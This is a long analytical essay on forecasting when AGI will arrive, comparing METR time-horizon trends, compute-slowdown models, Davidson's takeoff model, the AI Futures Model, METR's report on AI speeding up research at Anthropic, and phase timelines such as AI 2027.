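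The acceleration may also be narrower than the ECI suggests. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, the subjects in which a computer can most easily check answers. Several other curves fitted almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI gives no precise growth rate. It also acknowledges that its earlier method looks for a single break, although a real acceleration might be gradual.

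Some forecasters who rely on the trend expect it to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, gives a median estimate of about three years to AGI. It also predicts that growth will return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute.

### What happens if compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what slower growth in compute would do to the time horizon. In their model, Y is the 50% horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments:

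Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, the horizon depends only on effective compute. In the second, algorithmic progress depends on experiments, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as algorithms improve. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If E stopped growing, the growth rate of A would gradually fall toward zero.

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a company's research compute. They also take it as a fact that the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. For that to be true in this model, F has to be a power law, in which the horizon grows as effective compute raised to a constant power γ. The result is

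growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Only the last term can change, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, lengthening its doubling time from seven months to fourteen. At OpenAI, a tenfold increase in research compute accompanied a roughly tenfold increase in task length.

To check the power law, Whitfill and colleagues looked at Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose developers used nearly the same methods at several sizes. A single shared slope explained 91% of the variation in log horizon across 30 data points, after allowing for a different starting level for each family and benchmark. This rose to 95% after adjusting for how well each model balanced parameters and training text. However, they inferred most of these horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened for the largest models. The ECI scores above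 show a similar bend, with Llama 3.1 gaining 9.6 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters but 2.7 points between 70 and 405 billion, though the intervals are wide. Whitfill and colleagues call their evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

One forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which implies that compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would first complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029, the date from simple extrapolation. It would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than extrapolation suggests.

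The slowdown delays the stricter standard more because more of the progress toward it has to happen after growth slows. Suppose growth falls to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028. A milestone that the old trend put at the start of 2029 would arrive in 2031, two years late, and one that it put at the start of 2031 would arrive in 2037, six years late.

The model assumes a constant ratio between horizon growth and compute growth, but that assumption fails if compute didn't also start growing faster when the horizon did in 2024. The model also assumes that AI researchers can't speed up algorithmic progress without more compute. The spending projection dates from 2025, before OpenAI's revenue tripled, so the slowdown may come later than 2028. The seven-year figure is therefore only illustrative. The argument that a compute slowdown delays the hardest milestones most is more robust because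 it requires only that progress depend partly on compute.

### Benchmarks against real work

People who extrapolate these measures put current models well beyond METR's range. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared such estimates with figures AI companies had published about their own staff's use of AI. OpenAI released the first of these figures in *Research acceleration* (2026) and later updated them, and Google DeepMind followed with a similar chart.

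Naam estimates a task length of about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI at 80% success. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates derived from the ECI were 41 and 33 times longer, or roughly 6 and 9 hours respectively.

Part of the gap comes from which people METR timed. According to Naam, METR had estimated that an expert in a particular field might work up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people it timed. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is only three- or fourfold. Scoring probably accounts for some of it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with human review on tasks from real software projects, and found that agents often wrote working code that still needed changes before anyone could use it.

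A 33-fold gap needn't delay a forecast by much. It amounts to five doublings, which take fifteen months if each takes 89 days, or almost three years if each takes seven months. But this assumes that performance on real work grows as fast as performance on benchmarks, which Naam denies. By his reading, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. Four months is a short period, though, and the mix of tasks may have changed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents longer and more complex work. This could hold down the success rate even as the models improve. Researchers also avoid giving agents work they expect to go badly, which would raise the success rate.

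In November 2026, Epoch AI's Kelly Hong gave six models real tasks from the organisation, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI scores. An October report by Hong and Greg Burnham had found that frontier models handle well-defined tasks reliably but fail at the more open-ended parts of the work. The test covers only one employer's tasks and standards, but it is a direct example of models that top Epoch's capability index and still can't replace its staff.

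Progress on paid work is sometimes fast, however. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animation and data analysis, at least as well as a paid professional. The best result at its release was 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Fable 5 at 15.8%, while The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% and says the rise took eight months. Some of that gain came from better supporting software for the agents.

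Benchmarks can also understate what AI can do. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* points out that an agent may fail a task because a website asks it to prove it is human, even if it could have done everything else. The same article describes how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used Claude agents to build a compiler that can compile the Linux kernel. Agents can evidently finish some very long projects with precise specifications while failing short ones that depend on unstated context, so no single time horizon describes their performance on both.

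### Between a high score and AGI

Neither scale has a threshold for AGI. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to add one by placing groups of people on the same scales as the models, with a separate scale for each kind of ability. It finds that the best models reached the level of a skilled generalist in agentic work around the summer of 2026. In fluid intelligence they have probably passed the average person but still trail experts, and if they follow a straight-line trend, they would pass the highest human groups in 2027 and 2028. Four of its ten runs settled on a different placement of the human groups, which moves those dates by a few months to years.

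Even a reliable human-level mark on the index would cover only the skills that someone has made a test for. Benchmarks tend to test work that has a clear goal, requires no knowledge of what came before and can be graded quickly, but much of a job has none of these features. Nobody has measured whether models that score higher on the index are also better at deciding what to work on, or at noticing two months into a project that it has gone wrong.

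A forecaster who extrapolates the time horizon therefore has to judge how long a horizon would be enough. If one forecaster requires a month and another requires ten months, their dates differ by ten months when the horizon doubles every 89 days and by almost two years when it doubles every seven months. They can't use METR's suite to choose between these thresholds, because it has almost no tasks longer than two working days.

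## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

If AI systems help researchers build the next generation, each improvement can speed up the one after it. The growth rate then depends on how capable AI already is, so extending today's rate gives a date for AGI that is too late.

Let x be the orders of magnitude of effective compute gained from now on, and g the present growth rate. Without feedback, x grows at the constant rate g. With feedback,

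dx/dt = g × m(x)

where m(x) is the factor by which AI of that level speeds up progress. Suppose that effective compute grows 1 OOM a year, the target is 6 OOM away, and progress doubles in speed with every 2 OOM gained.

| Part of the gap | Years without feedback | Years with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 OOM | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Next 2 OOM | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Last 2 OOM | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 6.0 | 2.5 |

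The time for each step keeps halving, so on these assumptions effective compute would become infinite after 2.9 years. Something has to stop that, and the likeliest candidate is that ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues' equation, dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, allows for this. If AI supplies the research input E, and E grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency A, then

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

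When λ is larger than β, progress accelerates without extra hardware, and forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. When λ is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer than the last, even if AI does all the research.

### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's model of 2023 keeps Cotra's idea of a compute requirement but gives easy tasks a lower requirement than hard ones. He assumed that 10³⁶ FLOP would be enough to train AI that could do all the cognitive work people did in 2022, and 10³² FLOP enough for 20% of it. He calls the time between these two points takeoff. The model's code derives the rest of the curve from the 10,000-fold gap between them:

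| Share of cognitive tasks AI can do | Effective training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Just above 0% | 1 × 10³⁰ |
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| 20% | 1 × 10³² |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ |
| 100% | 1 × 10³⁶ |

The model then repeats a cycle:

1. Companies spend more on AI, and both hardware and software improve.
2. When a training run is large enough for a task, and there is enough compute to run the finished model, AI takes over that task. The people who did it move to work that AI can't do yet.
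3. Once AI can do 6% of cognitive tasks, investors notice its value and spending grows faster.
4. AI does part of the research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up both.
5. Larger effective training runs then automate more tasks, until none are left.

With Davidson's preferred inputs, AI can do 20% of cognitive work by about 2036 and all of it by about 2040, so takeoff lasts roughly three and a half years. In the original interactive version of the model, effective compute grew about 2.5x a year, and at that rate the four orders of magnitude between 20% and 100% would take ten years. Feedback and extra investment cut that time by almost two thirds. They have much less effect before 2036, when AI does little of the work.

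One published criticism, which Davidson helped improve, concerns the lower half of the curve. The critic raised the requirement for full automation to 10³⁹ FLOP and kept the requirement for 20% automation at 10³². Because the code stretches the whole curve, the requirement for 5% automation fell from 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and 6% automation arrived about 2.5 years earlier. Raising the requirement for the hardest tasks shouldn't lower it for the easiest ones. When the critic rewrote the code to keep the lower part of the curve fixed, the early milestones did not move.

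The critic also rejects Davidson's conclusion that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means an earlier AGI. This is true in the model because a wider gap means AI starts to help sooner. But a single obstacle could both slow takeoff and delay AGI. For example, if there were little data on the harder tasks, automation would stall and disappointed investors might withdraw. Changing one input at a time can't reveal such connections. The critic doesn't offer a better date, however.

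### The 2025 re-run

In 2025 another forecaster put newer data into Davidson's model. Two changes moved the date for full automation of the economy forward by about twelve years.

| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original | 2040 |
| Effective compute grows about 12x a year instead of 2.5x | Late 2034 |
| AI already automates 2.5% of AI research tasks | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

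The 12x combines Epoch AI's growth rates for physical compute and algorithmic efficiency. The 2.5% is a judgement. The forecaster thought that systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, and estimated their effective training compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP. On Davidson's curve, going from 1% to 100% automation takes about 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute. If those systems are at 2.5% on the curve, full automation would take about 2 × 10³² FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson's 10³⁶.

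The exact percentage has little effect on the date. At 1%, the requirement would be about 5 × 10³² FLOP, and growth of 12x a year would make up the difference in under five months. The assumption that those systems belong on the curve at all matters more. In 2023 Davidson argued that AI probably couldn't automate even 1% of tasks, because its economic impact was below $100 billion a year. Nobody had measured what share o1 could automate. If it was still below 1%, the requirement could be anywhere above 5 × 10³² FLOP, including Davidson's original figure, which would leave the date at late 2034 instead of six years earlier.

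The evidence for this estimate was indirect. METR had found that the best models of mid-2024 did about as well on its tasks as a skilled person working for 30 minutes. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, later models matched people who had roughly four hours, though people gained more from extra time. Neither result measures the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and the forecaster admits that the estimate is hard to ground in data. The re-run also uses the automated share of AI research tasks to find a position on a curve for the whole economy. AI is unusually good at programming, so it has probably automated more of AI research than of other work. The resulting position is also near the bottom of the curve, where the critic had shown that the shape is an artefact of the code.

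The re-run's projections for later years are even less reliable. In its central scenario, the effective compute of the largest models rises by about 10 OOM over 2028 and 2029, with about four of those coming from more efficient hardware. At the recent rate of 1.3x a year, FLOP per dollar would take 35 years to improve by four OOM. After allowing for limits on spending, the forecaster gives an average date of 2030, with scenarios from 2026 to 2035.

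### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025. It replaces both the brain and the share of automated tasks with METR's time horizon, and finds the requirement for its first milestone, the Automated Coder, in this way:

1. Plot the time horizon of past models against their effective compute and extend the curve.
2. Choose the horizon that would be long enough to replace a company's programmers.
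3. Read off the effective compute at that point.
4. Simulate the growth of compute, staff and algorithms, including the help that AI gives to research, until effective compute reaches that amount.

The forecasters draw the uncertain inputs from ranges and run the simulation many times, which produces a spread of dates.

The threshold in the second step is a guess, but a moderate error in it changes the forecast only slightly. The AI Futures Project reported that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his threshold from three years of human work to one, at 80% success. From Claude Mythos Preview's four hours, reaching one working year takes 9.0 doublings and reaching three takes 10.6. At four months per doubling, the lower threshold moves the forecast about six months earlier.

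The shape of the curve matters more. The forecasters expect each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches that. With Kokotajlo's December parameters, assuming a constant doubling time instead moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. A constant doubling time of four months, which is closer to the recent trend, gave 2030. METR has too few long tasks to show which shape is right.

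A company that can write any program instantly still has limited compute for experiments, so automating coding doesn't automate research. The model's second stage tracks research taste, because better taste gets more progress out of the same compute. The forecasters estimate that an experiment chosen by a top researcher is worth about four times as much as one chosen by a median researcher. In the model, an AI qualifies as a Superhuman AI Researcher when its taste matches that of the best human researcher.

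After that, the outcome depends on whether each doubling of AI's speed-up of research takes less time than the one before. In the group's earlier model, made for its scenario *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the median case of the December model, better taste alone makes each one take 1.2 times as long. Ten doublings together therefore take 3.2 times as long as the first one in the earlier model and 26 times as long in the later model. But doublings still got faster in 38% of the December simulations, and growth in compute adds to progress in all of them.

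### Why its dates moved later and then earlier

The *AI 2027* model put a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027 when its inputs were at their medians. The December model gave December 2031. The forecasters break down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is automated | 2 years |
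| New estimates for other inputs, mostly the time horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments becomes an input | 1 year |

The two-year item corrects the earlier model's assumption that if AI doubled the speed of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever. This was wrong because ideas get harder to find. The earlier model also contained a programming error that exaggerated how much AI systems at intermediate levels would help. The forecasters say these improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did. Repairing the model moved the forecast by five years, so its margin of error is large regardless of how wide its published distribution is.

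In December, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, adjusted for factors the model leaves out, was 2030, and Eli Lifland's was mid-2032. By April, they were mid-2028 and mid-2030. Apart from Kokotajlo's lower threshold, the main reason for the change was METR's revised task suite and results for new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

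In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement. One extends AI company revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1:

months to the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift at the milestone − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

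Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a milestone at 20x. These put the milestone 21 months away, in May 2028. The table varies the present uplift and the doubling time one at a time.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | Autumn 2027 |
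| 2x | 3.5 months | November 2027 |

The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is weak evidence because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledge that they may have unintentionally favored their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift formula before setting his inputs.

### How much AI already helps

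The lowest and highest values for present uplift, 1.04x and 4x, both come from attempts to measure it, and the forecasts they produce differ by two and a half years. The low value is one end of a range from a METR experiment with software developers. METR (2026) considers the experiment unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so the result is likely too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up.

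The 4x is the geometric mean of answers from Anthropic's staff in April 2026. The shortest estimates of the doubling time come from comparing it with the 1.25x from a similar survey seven months earlier. But the earlier figure was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, so part of the increase may come from differences in who was surveyed and how their answers were averaged. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

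Records of output have problems too. *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

The change in the pace of AI progress is more useful for a forecast than uplift. Even a perfect measure of uplift wouldn't show how fast AI is improving, because engineers who work faster but have to wait for experiments to finish don't speed up progress much.

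### METR's report on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure that quantity inside a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

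The argument has three parts. METR first compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025 on AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR then looked for other causes and was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. Finally, it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. If 80% of the extra 0.9 is due to AI, then

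1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The first part is a statistical estimate that somebody with the data could repeat. The 80% is a judgement, which METR calls substantially uncertain, and it also thinks that causes other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

The 1.9x estimate depends on which models are compared. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x under different analysis choices, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4x. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own trend would be the better guide. Overall, METR concludes that the pace is about twice the historical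 rate, but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

Some of the most important data points are models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) He adds that with only public models, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

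Staff who used the best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If overall progress was only 1.7 times as fast, the staff overestimate their gains, something other than their labour limits progress, or both. I think both are likely, because METR had doubts about earlier surveys, and experiments need compute as well as labour.

### The redactions and the critics

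Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster, and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

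METR saw no sign of bottlenecks large enough to prevent further acceleration, but according to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of them, so the public can't see METR's reasons. This redaction matters especially for forecasts because whether the present speed-up keeps growing or levels off depends on those bottlenecks.

METR also depends on Anthropic's cooperation. The magazine Mother Jones reports that one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. These are reasons for caution, but METR doesn't seem to have set out to find this result. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had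 estimated at least 1.5x in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

A more basic limitation is that the finding covers only well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to messier tasks, which neither a program nor a language model can easily grade. Research taste is similarly hard to grade, so a company could improve twice as fast on AECI without getting closer to automating the choice of experiments.

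OpenAI's data suggest a weaker effect. In November it published research that, according to Mother Jones, had richer data than METR's report and used a similar measure of progress. The research found only a small increase in how fast OpenAI's models were improving, even though many of its employees used AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Heavy use of AI therefore doesn't by itself show that the feedback is strong. The two results could both be right if the companies use AI differently, or if Anthropic's faster pace came partly from causes that OpenAI didn't share. But the results don't support assuming that a 1.7x speed-up from AI applies across the industry.

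### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts based largely on it. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to thezvi. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of such a system before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

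They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
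| A simple model by Davidson, assuming a software intelligence explosion | During 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than the number of rows suggests, because most of the methods rely on METR's report, on what AI company staff say about their own productivity, or on the same capability index. If those sources exaggerate the effect of AI, most of the dates are too early.

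The last method keeps only the simulated futures in which AI is speeding up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026, and records when they reach the milestone. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs from August, less than 4% of the simulations had a speed-up that large. Those few have unusually strong feedback, which leads quickly to a Superhuman AI Researcher. This is the correct way to update if the model is sound and the 1.7x is accurate, but observing a speed-up that was so rare in the simulations is also evidence against the model. The forecasters looked for an explanation and reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

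How fast AI's contribution is growing matters as much as its present size. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the model's dates moved later, because the speed-up tended to grow even faster in its other simulations. A simple calculation shows how sensitive the result is, assuming that the extra speed above 1x keeps doubling at the rate implied by the change from May to November.

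| Speed-up in May 2026 | Speed-up in November 2026 | Doubling time of the extra speed | Speed-up in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 1.7x | 3.3 months | 14x |
| 1.5x | 1.7x | 12.4 months | 2.5x |

Nobody measured the May value directly, and a difference of 0.3 in it is enough to change the forecast for 2027 from fast progress to explosive progress. The first row probably overstates the speedup anyway, because a shortage of compute for experiments would slow growth long before progress was 14 times as fast. Training time would slow it too. Better algorithms have to go into a new training run before they produce a better AI, and when the AI Futures Project added this delay to its model in August, the predicted takeoff became somewhat slower.

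Some people who accept that the feedback has begun still think the new dates are too early. thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also argues that METR's report should have changed forecasts less than it did, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things about their own progress for months.

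## Phase timelines compared with compute trends and expert surveys

A phase timeline lists successive stages of AI and forecasts how long each will last. Adding up the durations gives a date for the last stage. Each duration implies a rate of progress, because AI has to improve by some amount during that stage. The method is therefore not independent of the trends behind a compute forecast, even though the sum doesn't include FLOP, parameters or tokens.

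### Fixed steps, compute steps and blurry bands

In a 2023 discussion among forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo sketched six stages of AI progress, spaced exactly six months apart. The first, in early 2024, was a model better than GPT-4. By the fourth, in the third quarter of 2025, millions of people would be treating AI as a coworker, and superintelligence would arrive a year later. The sketch was faster than his actual forecast, which was for AGI around 2027 and superintelligence within a year of that.

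Another participant had said that seeing stage four would raise his probability of superintelligent AI within a few years from 6% to 30%. Forecasters can only use the stages to update their probabilities if people can tell when a stage has begun, but when these forecasters came back to the sketch, they couldn't agree whether AI had reached stage four or was still at stage three.

OpenAI's public goals also have fixed dates with no range. It aims to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These are targets rather than forecasts, because OpenAI decides how much to spend on reaching them.

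Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast uses steps of equal growth in effective compute instead of equal time, so the length of a step depends on how fast effective compute grows. A step of four orders of magnitude, for example, would take 7.2 years if effective compute grew 3.6x a year and 3.9 years if it grew 10.7x a year.

*Four Phases of AGI*, an essay for policymakers, describes AI passing from below-human to human-level, then to moderately superhuman, and finally to superintelligent, which it defines as able to win a power struggle against all of humanity. The phases have blurry edges and different widths. The essay gives one possible dating, with the human-level phase from 2025 to 2028 and the moderately superhuman phase from 2028 to 2035, if investment and development continue at their current rates. It adds that a phase could last longer because of shortages of data, hardware or electricity,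 or a deliberate decision to slow down. Its main argument, that each phase brings different risks, does not depend on these dates.

### The stages of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known phase timeline, is a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Through 2026, OpenBrain's AI gets better at coding and starts to speed up research. In early 2027, AI automates coding and China steals the company's model. By the end of that year, OpenBrain has superintelligence. The story has two endings, one in which the companies keep racing and one in which OpenBrain slows down to make its AI safer.

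The story gives each stage a single date, but the forecasts published with it use probability distributions. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. This is an AI that does the coding work of a company's best engineer, only faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. They then estimate how long each later stage would take:

1. Estimate how long human researchers would need to reach the next milestone without help from AI and without any increase in training compute.
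2. Estimate the progress multiplier at each milestone, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI's help than without it.
3. Let the multiplier rise from its value at the first milestone to its value at the second, and work out the calendar time.

If the multiplier grows exponentially from m₁ to m₂ as the work gets done, then

calendar time = human-only time × (1 − m₁/m₂) ÷ (m₁ × ln(m₂/m₁))

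The next table applies this formula to the forecast's median inputs and compares the results with the story.

| Stage | Human-only time | Multiplier | Calendar time | In the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months | 5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | 3 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence at every cognitive task | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | 1 month |

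Each stage needs about five times as much human research as the one before, yet takes less calendar time because the multiplier grows faster than the work. Together, the stages require 118 years of human research but take about ten months.

The inputs are judgements, and some have very wide ranges. The 80% range for how long humans alone would take to complete the last stage runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation puts superintelligence in April 2028, with an 80% range from June 2027 to after 2100. The story's date of December 2027 is one possible outcome within that range.

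In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, and the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. The most likely year can come well before the median when delays can be much longer than speed-ups, because the long tail of late dates makes the median later.

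A detailed story can similarly leave out surprises. Lifland gives the example of a major event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely course for each month will never include the event, even though the chance of it happening at least once in 33 months is 63%.

### What a duration means in compute

Multiplying a phase's length by the yearly growth in OOM gives the amount of effective compute that developers gain during it.

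| Phase | Length | Gain at 3.6x a year | Gain at 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage of Kokotajlo's 2023 sketch | 6 months | 0.3 OOM | 0.5 OOM |
| Between OpenAI's two goals | 18 months | 0.8 OOM | 1.5 OOM |
| A two-year phase | 2 years | 1.1 OOM | 2.1 OOM |
| The moderately superhuman phase, 2028 to 2035 | 7 years | 3.9 OOM | 7.2 OOM |

A two-year phase covers a 13-fold increase in effective compute at the slower growth rate and a 114-fold increase at the faster one. Two forecasters who both predict a two-year phase may therefore have quite different ideas of how much AI has to improve.

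A forecaster who gives every phase the same length assumes that effective compute grows steadily and that the milestones are equally spaced along it. Suppose that the second assumption is true and each of four phases takes 2.1 OOM. The total still depends on the first assumption:

| Growth in effective compute | Length of each phase (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 10.7x a year | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 |
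| Pace doubles after each phase because AI speeds up research | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 3.75 |
| Falls to 3.6x a year after four years because inputs run short | 2, 2, 3.7, 3.7 | 11.4 |

Feedback and shortages can also occur together. AI might make research much faster in the third phase while a chip shortage slows the fourth, and the total could then be close to eight years without a steady trend.

Equal spacing between phases is just as doubtful. *Takeoff Forecast* gives human-only times of 4, 19 and 95 years, so the longest is about 24 times the shortest. It also assumes no growth in training compute, so a chart of the largest training run would stay flat from the superhuman coder to superintelligence and show no sign of the takeoff.

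### Adding up uncertain phases

Four phases of exactly two years each add up to eight years. The length of each phase could instead follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of two years and a 90% range of one to four years. The range for the total would then depend on whether phases tend to be long or short together.

| Relation between phases | Median total | 90% range |
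|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8.5 years | 6 to 12 years |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 8.3 years | 5 to 14 years |
| Fully correlated | 8 years | 4 to 16 years |

If the phase lengths are independent, a long phase often offsets a short one, so the total varies less. The median total is slightly above eight years because a phase can overrun by more than it can finish early. Full correlation removes the offsetting, which widens the 90% range for a forecast starting at the end of 2026 from between late 2032 and early 2039 to between 2030 and 2042.

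The correlated rows are more realistic if compute drives progress, because slower growth in effective compute than expected would lengthen every phase. A forecaster who treats the phases as independent will then be overconfident, even if the range for each phase is reasonable. Full correlation overstates the connection between phases, since some obstacles, such as a lack of training tasks for one skill, affect only one phase.

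Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, made this kind of calculation for the period before the superhuman coder. They started from the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, the set of research engineering problems. They then listed what such a system would still lack and estimated how many months closing each gap would take at 2024's pace of progress. Two professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch did the same.

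| Remaining gap (median, in months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Enough speed and low enough cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
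| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

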